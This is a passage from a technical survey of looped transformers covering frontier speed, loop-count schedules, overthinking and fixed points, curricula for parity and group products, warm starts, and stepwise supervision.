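Zhang and colleagues call $n/T_{\text{train}}$ the demand of a schedule. A frontier slower than the demand leaves the last positions unsolved, so the loss penalizes it, but the loss is the same for every frontier that is fast enough. In their trained models, the speed nevertheless matched the minimum almost exactly:

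$$v \approx \frac{n}{T_{\text{train}}}.$$

A power law fitted to 23 models at eight levels of demand, spanning an eightfold range, had an exponent of $0.98 \pm 0.04$ (95% confidence interval) with $R^2 = 0.99$. Doubling the demand therefore multiplied the speed by about 1.97.

The table below applies the law to 32 elements from $S_4$. The last column gives the median share of a 64-element input that the frontier solved when the models ran for 2.5 times as many loops as their schedule sets for that length.

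| $T_{\text{train}}$ | Demand | Measured speed | Loop at which position 20 is solved | Share of 64 elements solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.00 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.00 | 5 | 0.00 |

A model trained with 64 loops for 32 elements slowed to 0.51 positions per loop. Blocks of the same size can solve four positions per loop, so limited capacity doesn't explain the slow pace. The fast frontiers failed on inputs twice the training length, although they had more than enough loops in principle. The test can't show whether they broke down partway or finished and then lost their answers. The rows for 32 and 8 loops come from only two runs each.

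The law has limits that depend on the task, which Zhang and colleagues summarize by confining the speed to a band:

$$v \approx \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{n}{T_{\text{train}}},\; v_{\text{free}},\; v_{\max}\right).$$

On parity, models advance at least about 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops training allows. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the operation being so simple that attention can combine several bits in one loop as easily as one. On $A_5$, speed levels off at high demand. Demands of 0.5, 1 and 2 positions per loop gave speeds of 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90, but a demand of 4 gave only about 2.5, probably because the block has to store a $60 \times 60$ table of products. On another task, the models followed the law when loops were plentiful but stopped forming a frontier when loops were scarce.

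The logarithmic schedule is an exception because the speed it requires changes with length. It allows eight loops for 32 elements, which requires a speed of 4 elements per loop, but six loops for eight elements, which requires only 1.3. The small $S_4$ models learned a median speed of 2.0, too slow for the longest inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a compromise near the middle of the range. Their figure gives the average required speed as 4, but that value applies only at length 32. The average over all lengths up to 32 is about 2.2, close to the speed the models learned. Small models reached a speed of 4 when every length required it, so the changing requirement explains the shortfall better than model size does.

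Zhang and colleagues present the law as an empirical regularity, not a theorem. Showing that training avoids faster solutions would require finding such solutions and establishing that they are equally easy to train, which they did not attempt. The law also describes only the runs that learned the task. On $A_5$ with one loop per element, only eight of 22 seeds did.

The law also gives a stopping rule, which is to measure the speed $\hat v$ at training lengths and then run a longer input of $n$ elements for $\lceil n/\hat v \rceil$ loops. For 48 elements and a speed of 2, this gives 24 loops. The logarithmic schedule gives only nine, enough for 18 positions at that speed. In Zhang and colleagues' test on 48 elements, the rule came close to the best accuracy of any loop count. Retraining a finished model on a different schedule also changes its speed, as the next section describes.

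### More loops than the training task needs

Additional training loops can remain useful well beyond the number needed to reach maximum accuracy on the training distribution. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer blocks on a 4-hop induction task, similar to Sanford and colleagues' task, with 12 tokens drawn from an alphabet of four. They trained separate models with 1 to 48 loops, scored only the final answer, and averaged over eight seeds. Training used only sequences in which the positions visited by the four hops had an even sum, and the harder test used those with an odd sum.

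Accuracy on new even-sum sequences was close to 100% from about two loops, but accuracy on odd-sum sequences kept rising until about 44 loops. The two-loop model applies its one layer only twice, while Sanford and colleagues' trained models needed four layers for four hops, so it probably relies on some regularity of the short even-sum sequences. A developer who chose the loop count by validation accuracy on even-sum sequences would have stopped at two.

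Xue and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. In a small case of their first example, the true rule moves five points around a cycle, $0 \to 1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 0$, and training covers every point except 4. A learner that can choose any function can send 4 to any of the five points and still have zero training loss.

If the function must also be some step $g$ applied six times, every output lies on a cycle of $g$, because there are only five points. Point 4 therefore cannot go to 2, 3 or 4, since point 1 would then be an output that lies on no cycle. It also cannot go to 1, since that would create a cycle of four points, which no rearrangement can produce when applied an even number of times, so only the true rule remains.

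The benefit does not increase steadily with the loop count. With seven applications, the wrong rule that sends 4 to 1 is possible again, and with ten the true rule is impossible. According to the theorem, for some cycle sizes, nearly all sufficiently large loop counts leave only the true rule. For a cycle of 2,311 points, at least three quarters of sufficiently large loop counts do so.

Their second example is closer to a transformer. A linear model performs regression on prompts with unlimited examples, in which the inputs have variance 0.5 or 1.5 in every direction. The model fits both training variances exactly for every even number of iterations $k$. On new prompts with variance 0.8, the squared error, as a share of the error from always outputting zero, is

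$$\left(\frac{0.2^k - 0.5^k}{1 - 0.5^k}\right)^2.$$

This is 0.078 for two iterations, 0.0042 for four and 0.000015 for eight. With few iterations, the weights can fit the two training variances but work poorly at variances between them. With more iterations, fitting both variances pushes the weights towards gradient descent, which works at any variance in this range.

In another theorem, Xue and colleagues attribute such gains to regularization that penalizes shortcuts more than the intended computation. They trained their looped transformers without weight decay, so any such penalty would have to come from the optimizer. They caution that some shortcuts may survive extra loops, in which case training with more loops would not help.

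Kohli and colleagues studied questions whose facts the model must store in its weights, such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". In one experiment, training included 40,000 single facts, and the test asked two-hop questions about the 5% that had never appeared in a two-hop question during training. A four-layer block that ran once always failed. With two loops the block began to succeed, and its accuracy converged after about 7,000 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for four loops.

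An untied eight-layer model, as deep as the two-loop model, also failed completely. It looked up the first fact correctly, but nothing in training had pushed its later layers to store facts that appeared only on their own. In the looped model, the second loop reuses the first loop's layers and therefore the facts stored in them.

### Sampling the loop count

Kohli and colleagues then compared fixed loop counts with random ones on longer chains. Their graph had 200 entities and ten relations, each of which permuted the entities. In an earlier version whose relations were not permutations, models appeared to answer 80-hop questions, but patching showed that they were guessing from the last few relations. Training added one hop whenever the model reached 95% accuracy on the current length. The random schedule drew one loop count per batch from a Poisson distribution, limited to two to eight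 loops.

| Training loops | Most hops learned in training | Most hops solved with extra test loops | The same, when every model trains on up to 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| Random, 2 to 8 | More than 19 | More than 24 | 19 |

The last column separates the effect of the loop schedule from that of the training data. When the data are the same, random loop counts extrapolate no further than a fixed eight, so their advantage in the third column comes from learning longer chains during training. But they use less compute. With the Poisson mean of 4 that Kohli and colleagues report for this range, a batch averages about 4.1 loops, and only about one batch in 20 runs all eight.

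Kohli and colleagues conclude that the largest number of training loops determines how far a model can extrapolate, but their other results qualify this. When they raised the maximum of the random range of training loops from 8 to 12 and 16, the ratio of the longest solved chain to the longest trained chain showed no consistent trend. The comparison also depends on initializing the blocks' output matrices to zero. With ordinary initialization, results varied widely across five seeds of a five-loop model, and one seed gained nothing from extra loops.

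Random loop counts also make results less dependent on the seed. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* trained a three-layer block on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits and tested it on 20 to 60 digits. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.087 with a fixed 20 loops, compared with the 0.122 mentioned earlier for one loop per digit. Adding a random offset of up to five loops to the one-per-digit count reduced the spread and raised typical accuracy. An offset of up to ten also reduced the spread, but typical accuracy fell again.

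These accuracies are generous because the best loop count was picked using the correct answer, so they show only that a correct prediction appeared at some loop. Random training also made the predictions change less from loop to loop, which narrows the gap between these accuracies and the accuracy at a loop count chosen without knowing the answer.

When the number of training loops is sampled from a range, the smallest number in the range seems to matter most in language modelling. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained models of 46 to 110 million parameters on two billion tokens. One schedule always used two loops, another sampled from one to six, and a third sampled from two to four. Sampling from two to four gave the best looped model, with a loss of 2.909 nats against 2.951 for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. Running it at twice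 its trained depth raised the loss by 0.038, which cancels almost all of that advantage. The minimum probably matters because a range starting at one requires a single pass to give a complete prediction, so the later passes learn only small corrections.

A model can also learn when to stop. In the addition study, a small extra component assigned a probability to each loop count, and training sampled one count and used the negative loss as the reward. On addition, bracket matching and listing unique symbols, this method gave the highest accuracy on inputs longer than those in training, and the lowest spread. The researchers warn that it can also stabilize a computation that doesn't extrapolate.

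Popescu and colleagues found less favourable results for a different method, in which a learned gate weights the loss of every loop. On modular arithmetic, models trained with fixed loss weights and a simple rule that stops when the model is confident often matched or outperformed the gated models. They then fitted new gates to models that had already finished training, and the results suggested that the weakness came mainly from the hidden states that joint training produces, not from the gates.

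### Overthinking and fixed points

The loss is not computed for loops beyond the largest training count, so a model's answer may change there. Zhang and colleagues' models for $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, trained on the logarithmic schedule, were 75% accurate on 32 elements at eight loops but only 5% accurate at 48. Models trained on prefix sums with one loop per bit stayed at about 75% from 24 to 48 loops. Zhang and colleagues conclude that schedules with more loops produce stable models, and cite $S_5$ models that kept improving up to 32 loops. But these models process one position per loop, so they finish 32 elements only at loop 32, where the test stops. The test therefore could not show whether further loops would make them less accurate.

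A block that has provably learned an algorithm may still be useful only for a limited range of loop counts, like the connectivity block in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*.

One remedy is to choose which loop's output to use after training. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* uses the output from the most confident iteration. Kohli and colleagues stop when the prediction changes little between loops and its entropy is also low. Stopping based on small changes alone often ended the run too early, while entropy was still high.

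Other remedies change the training or the architecture. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that convolutional networks needed recall, which feeds the original input back in at every loop, to avoid overthinking. They also introduced a progressive loss, which trains the network to continue from partly finished states. Zhang and colleagues report that these networks solve 512-bit prefix sums after training on 32 bits, while their own looped transformers fail between 128 and 256 bits. They suggest that the convolutional networks do better because convolutions move information only locally, which forces the computation to be serial and protects it from distant interference.

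*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, by Labovich, explains why recall matters. Labovich argues that one can trust a loop to run indefinitely only if it settles at a correct fixed point. In a loop without recall, the condition $F(h^*) = h^*$ has as many equations as unknowns, so the fixed points are isolated for almost all weights. The input can then affect the final state only by determining which fixed point the loop reaches.

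A loop whose state is a single number shows the difference. The plain loop $h \leftarrow 0.5h + 1$ approaches 2 from any starting value. If the input $x$ is the starting value, its influence halves in every loop and falls to about 0.1% after ten. With recall, the loop $h \leftarrow 0.5h + x$ approaches $2x$, so the result depends on the input and remains stable.

Labovich's experiments fit this account. One-layer blocks without recall, trained on 32-bit prefix sums and tested on 512-bit ones, scored 0% in every configuration. On chess and sudoku, where the input size stays the same, some scored above 0%, but none came close to the blocks with recall. The theory also shows that combining recall with normalization of each loop's output reliably allows stable fixed points that depend smoothly on the input.

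A plain loop with isolated fixed points can still work in principle, because the hand-designed block with a count can have a separate final state for each of its finitely many inputs. The greater obstacle is that the starting state's influence vanishes, which weakens the signal from which training would have to learn those states. Recall doesn't always help. Kohli and colleagues report that it did not fix overthinking on their multi-hop questions.

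A related property is path independence, meaning that the loop reaches the same final state for a given input wherever it starts. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) linked it to better results on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested a score for this property on the three groups of 16 models described earlier. Its rank correlation with accuracy on longer inputs was 0.31 for $S_4$, −0.66 for $A_5$ and 0.21 for parity, each weaker than the correlation between accuracy and whether the frontier finished. The value for $A_5$ is probably negative because the failed runs also settle reliably, but at wrong answers.

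Some tasks benefit from a loop that doesn't settle on one answer. *Best-of-Depth* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) trains on the lowest loss among all loops, so the target needs to appear only once. Its main task was to complete a ten-queens board with five queens already in place, which can have several solutions. Within 64 loops, the model trained this way visited 91% of the valid solutions, compared with 46% for a model trained on its final loop. On a task with a single answer, however, this loss would not require the model to keep the answer after finding it, so the walk block without a count would satisfy it.

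### When random loop counts lead to a repeatable step

Training with a random loop count requires the model's answer to stay the same when the number of loops changes, but it doesn't determine how the model reaches that answer. For example, with the offset of up to five, training on a ten-step walk on a 16-node cycle would sample between five and 15 loops.

| Block | Loop counts with the right answer |
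|---|---|
| One step per loop, no count | 1 of 11 |
| One step per loop, with a count | 6 of 11 |
| Two steps per loop, with a count | 11 of 11 |
| Whole answer in the first loop, then no change | 11 of 11 |

The random schedule rules out the block that never stops. It also penalizes the correct one-step block, which needs at least ten loops, and it can't distinguish the two-step block from one that does everything in its first loop. Both of these blocks have a stable end state, but only the two-step block has a step that extra loops could repeat to handle longer walks.

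The required speed also depends on the length. With an offset of up to five, a frontier must solve 2 positions per loop at length 10 but only 1.4 at length 19. With an offset of up to ten, any input of 11 or fewer positions may get a single loop. If addition works digit by digit, this variation in speed is another case of mixed demand and may be part of why the wider offset lowered accuracy.

A model must learn a repeatable step when the training inputs need more work than the block can do in its shortest run. Kohli and colleagues' data met this condition. An untied four-layer model learned only two or three hops, while the looped models trained on chains of up to 16 hops or more. A run of two loops could cover only a few hops of such a chain, so the model had to use more loops for the rest. With extra loops at test time, models went from the 12 hops they were trained on to 19, which is direct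 evidence that they could repeat the step beyond training.

Without that pressure, stability is weak evidence of what a model has learned. In Kolokolov's models with a fixed count of two, the direction of the hidden state converged when the loop ran beyond its trained depth, but the loss grew. The loop-use test from the second section distinguishes a model that has learned a step it can repeat from one that has learned to hold an answer. With more loops, the first solves progressively longer inputs, while the second's predictions only stop changing.

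## Curricula, warm starts and supervision of intermediate steps

A loop schedule can penalize a block that has no repeatable step, but it doesn't help training find one. In tasks such as hidden parity and chains of unknown maps, the final answer carries almost no signal about any single step. Designers can add signal through the choice of examples, the starting weights or the labels. Each of these can also give the model information about the algorithm, so a success may show less about what training finds without help.

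### Sparse inputs for parity

With uniformly random bits, no single bit correlates with the parity of a hidden subset $S$ of two or more positions. If most of the bits are $+1$, some individual bits do correlate with it. An input with a single $-1$ at position $i$ shows whether $i$ is in $S$, because its label is $-1$ if $i$ is in $S$ and $+1$ otherwise.

The same holds on average for inputs with a few $-1$s. Let each bit have mean $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and let $S$ have $k$ elements. If $i$ belongs to $S$, multiplying the label by $x_i$ removes that bit from the product, which leaves $k-1$ independent bits with a mean product of $\mu^{k-1}$. Subtracting the product of the separate means, $\mu \cdot \mu^k$, gives the covariance between the bit and the label:

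$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, p_S) = \begin{cases} \mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1} & i \in S \\ 0 & i \notin S \end{cases}$$

For $k = 15$, the covariance peaks at about 0.049 when roughly 3% of the bits are $-1$, and it is zero for uniform bits, where $\mu = 0$.

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that the order of the examples can matter even when the data do not change. A small fraction $\rho$ of the inputs is sparse, with few $-1$s, and the rest are uniform. For $\rho = d^{-4}$, where $d$ is the number of input bits, a two-layer ReLU network learns any parity of fixed size in about $d$ steps if it trains on the sparse inputs first. If the examples arrive in random order, no fully connected network of similar size can learn a parity of six or more bits in fewer than about $d^2$ steps, because the uniform examples far outnumber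 the sparse ones in every batch.

The gap is between $d$ and $d^2$, far from exponential. The negative half of the proof covers gradient descent with added noise and batches of at least about $1/\rho^2$ examples, or $10^{16}$ for $d = 100$. The experiments show the same qualitative advantage in more ordinary settings. According to the same paper, *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) had already shown that sparse inputs help such networks, but with an argument that relied on a single, very large gradient step.

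Sorting these examples requires only counting the $-1$s, so the curriculum doesn't reveal which bits matter. Other curricula reveal much more. Bu and colleagues study a transformer that writes its partial parities as tokens and receives a reward of 1 when its last token is correct. The feed-forward part, which combines two bits, is fixed, and the transformer must learn which position to read at each step.

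At first the model chooses among roughly $d$ positions at random. If any choice in the chain is wrong, the final bit is still right half the time. Choosing the correct first position therefore raises the expected reward only when all later choices are also correct, so the advantage is exponentially small in the length of the chain. One curriculum stops the model after $\ell$ steps and compares its output with the parity of the first $\ell$ hidden bits. A correct choice then immediately raises the reward by about $1/d$.

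Detecting an advantage of size $g$ takes on the order of $1/g^2$ trials, so for $k$ hidden bits the bounds are about $d^{2k+2}$ examples without the curriculum and $(k+1)d^2$ with it. In a test with eight bits, three of them hidden, the curriculum needed 76 examples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million. But the designer must know the hidden positions and their order to score the shortened chains, so this curriculum supplies the intermediate results.

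### Composition by doubling

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* shows how, for chains of hidden permutations, the gradient on short examples directly encodes the hidden permutation. The prompt lists $k$ fresh permutations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$, and token $(i,j)$ holds $\sigma_i(j)$. A one-round question about $(i,j)$ has the label $\sigma_i(\pi_i(j))$, where $\pi_i$ is hidden and the same in every prompt.

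Before training, attention is uniform. The first gradient step raises the attention from the query to the one token in each list that holds the label. In list $i$, that token is always at position $\pi_i(j)$, because $\sigma_i$ is one-to-one. In the other lists, its position varies randomly from prompt to prompt. Averaged over many prompts, only the link from $j$ to $\pi_i(j)$ grows, and this is the link that the hidden permutation defines.

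For a two-round question, the label matches a token in list $i+1$ at position $\pi_{i+1}(\sigma_i(\pi_i(j)))$. Since $\sigma_i$ is random, that position is unrelated to $j$, so the average gradient for any link from $j$ is zero. Once the first layer works, position $(i,j)$ holds the result of its first round, $m = \sigma_i(\pi_i(j))$, and the token at position $m$ of the next list always holds the answer to the two-round question. By the same argument, the second layer can learn to attend to that token, and each later layer doubles the number of rounds.

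The paper proves that an untied transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers learns the whole task when trained on a curriculum of 1, 2, 4, …, $k$ rounds. Each stage takes one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the readout. The number of examples is of order $k^4 N^6$ for $N$ symbols, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling $k$ multiplies the number of examples by 16, whereas it roughly squares the lower bound for training on full-length chains alone.

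A second theorem covers training on a mixture of all these lengths instead of in stages. A layer whose attention is still uniform passes on no useful signal, so the layers after it have zero gradient. The layers therefore learn in order, one per gradient step, without a schedule. In an experiment with an ordinary transformer and the Adam optimizer, 100,000 examples with one, two or four rounds were enough to learn the four-round task, while training only on four-round examples failed.

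These proofs fix the matrices that copy information between positions to match the construction, and they give each stage its own layer. Once a layer is trained, its gradient nearly vanishes, so later stages barely change it. The theorems don't cover looped blocks, which would have to learn every stage with the same weights, so learning a later stage could reuse an earlier step or damage it.

### Where the training steps go

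In the looped models of Kohli and colleagues, the hop-by-hop curriculum described earlier took far longer on the first few hops than on later ones. A model with random loop counts needed more than 1.3 million steps to master questions of up to four hops. Each further hop, up to 19, took at most about 8,000 steps. After training on 20 hops, as few as 50 steps on 21-hop questions alone were enough to exceed 90% accuracy.

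Kohli and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the rule, and that the model can then extend it quickly. The short examples matter most in the long first phase because only they reward a single look-up. The result also makes failed runs hard to interpret, since a run stopped after 100,000 steps would have looked hopeless on this task.

### Two groups of equal complexity

Zhang and colleagues study running products, a task that separates the difficulty of learning one step from the difficulty of repeating it. To multiply a sequence of group elements, a model needs the group's multiplication table and a way to apply it to its own earlier result. The task is in the same complexity class for $A_5$, which has 60 elements, and $S_5$, which has 120, because neither group is solvable in the algebraic sense used earlier.

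Yet under a curriculum of increasing length, some runs learned $A_5$ and none learned $S_5$. The difference was already present for products of only two elements. Zhang and colleagues counted the training steps that a two-layer block needed to reach 98% accuracy on such pairs:

| Group | Elements | Entries in the table | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_4$ | 24 | 576 | about 500 | not reported |
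| $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ | 60 | 3,600 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| $A_5$ | 60 | 3,600 | about 4,000 | not reported |
| $S_5$ | 120 | 14,400 | not within 40,000 | 6,500 |

Complexity theory can't explain this pattern, because its classes describe how the required depth grows with sequence length, and the products of two elements form a finite table whichever group is used. The size of the table explains most of the differences, though $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ is easier than $A_5$, whose table has the same number of entries, perhaps because addition modulo 60 has a simpler structure.

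They then trained the wider model in a different order, with 20,000 steps on pairs alone followed by 42,000 steps on sequences of up to 4, 8, 16 and 32 elements. All ten runs of this operator-first curriculum learned $S_5$, and each got at least 92% of sequences entirely right at twice the longest training length.

The earlier failure was therefore a problem of optimization. The architecture can express the solution, since gradient descent found it in all ten runs after a change to the training alone. It is still unclear whether the narrower model failed on pairs because it had too little width or too few steps.

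The reason the order matters is less clear. Because every position has a label, each longer sequence already contains a labelled two-element product at its second position. The length curriculum therefore included the easy signal but mixed it with signals from later positions. Those later labels are uninformative until the table is nearly right, for the same reason that a half-right map gets almost no credit in a long chain, and they may act as noise that slows the learning of the table. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a deadlock but did not isolate its cause. The standard curriculum also ran for at most 48,000 steps, compared with 62,000 for the operator-first one, and they report no control with equal training time.

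Learning $S_5$ this way did not produce a loop that holds its answer indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues report the frontier for two runs, where it covered a median of 56% of a 64-element input after 160 loops. At one position per loop, 64 loops should be enough to cover the whole input.

### Warm starts across loop schedules

For $A_5$, the main obstacle was chaining products. With one loop per element, eight of the 22 runs that started from random weights learned to multiply long sequences. The other 14 never got past the second position, so they failed at the first product that uses the model's own earlier result as an input.

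A warm start begins training from the weights of a model that has already solved a related problem. Zhang and colleagues took models trained with one loop per element and retrained them for 14,000 steps on the logarithmic schedule. They also did the reverse for $S_4$.

| Group | Change of schedule | Successful runs | Frontier speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_5$ | One loop per element → logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
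| $S_4$ | One loop per element → logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| $S_4$ | Logarithmic → one loop per element | 4 of 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The retrained models kept the serial method but changed how many products they computed per loop. Together with the failures at the third position, this suggests that it is hard to train a block to apply the multiplication table to its own output, but easy to adjust the number of products it computes per loop.

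Comparing the four successes in four warm-started runs with the eight in 22 from random weights overstates the benefit of warm starts. The warm starts used weights from runs that had already succeeded, and obtaining such weights from random ones takes nearly three runs on average. The two counts also come from different schedules. For the logarithmic schedule from random weights, Zhang and colleagues report only that the outcomes were again all or nothing, and weaker. Four runs would also all succeed one time in 16 if the true success rate were only one half.

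A model can transfer successfully and still fail on some sequences. On 32-element inputs, the retrained $A_5$ models were right at 76% of positions after 12 to 16 loops and at 13% after 48. Their frontier speed of 2 is too slow for the eight loops the new schedule allows, and they also acquired that schedule's narrow range of useful loop counts.

### What a spread between seeds says about discovery

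The 22 runs on $A_5$ shared an architecture, a task and a training recipe, but about a third of them discovered a serial algorithm and the rest did not. Small experiments give poor estimates of this success rate. Three runs drawn at random from these 22 would all fail 24% of the time and all succeed 4% of the time, so an experimenter who stopped after three seeds could easily have reported that the task is unlearnable. The ladder of weight tying described earlier used three seeds per setting, so one failed setting on $A_5$ is weak evidence, although failures in many settings are hard to attribute to luck.

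Runs that all master the training task can also differ on longer inputs. All four of Zhang and colleagues' models with one loop per bit computed prefix sums of 32 bits without error. On 64 bits, two still made no errors and the other two got no string entirely right. In a larger set of models, accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 10% to 95% across seeds of the same recipe.

A claim that training discovers an algorithm therefore needs a success criterion, a number of runs and a training budget. It is unknown whether the 14 failed $A_5$ runs could have succeeded with far more training steps. The long first phase in Kohli and colleagues' experiments suggests caution about treating these failures as final, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

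### Revealing one token per loop

Training often ends with a serial frontier, so forcing a serial computation from the start might make learning easier. Zhang and colleagues tried this by revealing the input one token per loop. The model cannot attend to a token before that token's loop, so it cannot finish early or work in parallel.

This worked on parity and generalized to inputs four times as long as those in training, but it failed on every group task, including $A_5$. Adding a loss at each loop on the part of the sequence revealed so far did not help, even though this loss gives the model the correct partial product at each step.

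The result is surprising because the unrestricted models that solve $A_5$ with one loop per element also advance one position per loop. The block can evidently do this kind of computation, and training finds it more easily when all the tokens are visible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the input schedule can't install the mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments leave some room for other explanations. The multiplication table for parity has four entries and the one for $A_5$ has 3,600, so gradual release may fail on $A_5$ for the same reason that the length curriculum fails on $S_5$, because the model must learn the table and its repeated use together. They did not combine gradual release with an operator-first stage. They also do not report how many seeds they ran on $A_5$. If they ran four and gradual release made no difference to the success rate, all four would fail about one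 time in six.

### Labels for every loop

Other studies have found that supervising each step helps. In Kim and Suzuki's parity experiments, correct intermediate values let the model learn a task it otherwise could not. Zhang and colleagues also cite two lines of work that match supervision to the iterations of a loop. Yu and colleagues' loop-aligned reasoning trains each loop to correspond to one step of a written chain of thought. Neural algorithmic reasoning trains networks to carry out classical algorithms using hints, which record the algorithm's state after each step, such as the current distance estimates in a shortest-path search. The network learns to reproduce each hint at the matching iteration.

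According to Zhang and colleagues, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found in 2023 that networks trained without hints tend towards parallel strategies. Zhang and colleagues' looped transformers also had no labels for individual loops, but they learned a serial frontier. The networks and tasks differ, so the findings need not conflict, but they show that removing the labels doesn't always lead to the same algorithm.

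Wu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of supervision. They trained five pairs of models with eight loops on eight-step permutation walks. The models in each pair started from identical weights and trained on the same sequence of examples. One model had a loss only on the output of loop 8. The other, the stepwise model, also had to predict the node at step $t$ after loop $t$, so its loss added the average cross-entropy of the first seven loops to the loss on loop 8.

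When Wu and colleagues ran a ninth loop, the models trained on final answers generally kept the answer, while those trained with the stepwise loss moved on to the next node. The stepwise loss thus produced something close to the hand-designed block without a count. Every training query asked for eight steps and ran for eight loops, so the models never had to stop during training. In the steering tests described earlier, the stepwise models took single steps reliably but rarely took double steps.

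Labels for every loop therefore fix both the size and the content of the step. The total loss was also larger in the stepwise runs, which Wu and colleagues did not adjust for, so gradient scale may explain part of the difference.

Wu and colleagues found a stronger effect in the language model Ouro. In their task, each step deletes the leftmost adjacent pair of antonyms from a sequence, and the model must name the pair deleted at a given step. They fine-tuned two copies on the first four deletions, using four loops. The copy trained with a label at every loop made one deletion per loop. The copy trained on final answers got 255 of 256 requests right by the third loop.

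They then froze both copies and trained a linear map to steer each through up to eight deletions in four loops. On deletions five to eight, the copy trained on final answers reached 98.0% accuracy and the stepwise copy 7.8%. Without the map, both scored zero. The stepwise copy made one deletion per loop, which is too slow for eight deletions in four loops, and the map could not speed it up. The copies' training requests also differed, because the stepwise copy always had to make four deletions and the other had to name the result of a particular one.

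### Finding an algorithm and being taught one

All these methods can produce a block that carries out a sequence of steps, but they differ in how much they leave for training to find. The table orders them roughly by how much the designer specifies.

| Training | What the designer specifies about the steps | What training must still find |
|---|---|---|
| Walks scored on the final node | Nothing beyond the answer | The steps, their size and whether to stop |
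| Parity with sparse inputs first | Nothing, only an order of examples | Which bits matter |
| Running products with a label at every position | Every partial product, but not when to compute it | The multiplication table, its reuse and the pace |
| Operator-first $S_5$ | The same, and that pairs come before chains | The same, with the table first |
| Chains of 1, 2, 4, … rounds | Results at each doubling, and part of the weights | The look-ups in each layer |
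| Walks scored at every loop | The node after each loop | A block that performs one look-up |
| Gradual release with a loss at every loop | Each partial product and its loop | A block that multiplies once per loop |

By this standard, training partly discovered the serial frontier on group products. The labels contain every intermediate result, so the model did not have to learn which quantities to compute. But they don't specify which loop should compute each result, and a parallel scan would fit them equally well, so the order and pace came from training rather than from the labels. In the stepwise walks, the one-node-per-loop trajectory is itself a training target, so observing it afterwards is weak evidence of what a looped transformer would learn without that target.

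A curriculum can also favour one algorithm without labels for individual loops. In a sequence of 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds, each task combines two copies of the previous one, which suits a block that doubles the number of rounds it covers with each loop. Adding one hop at a time, as Kohli and colleagues did, suits a block that repeats a single look-up. Training the same looped block on both sequences, with the same longest chain and loop count, would show how much the curriculum itself influences which algorithm the block learns.
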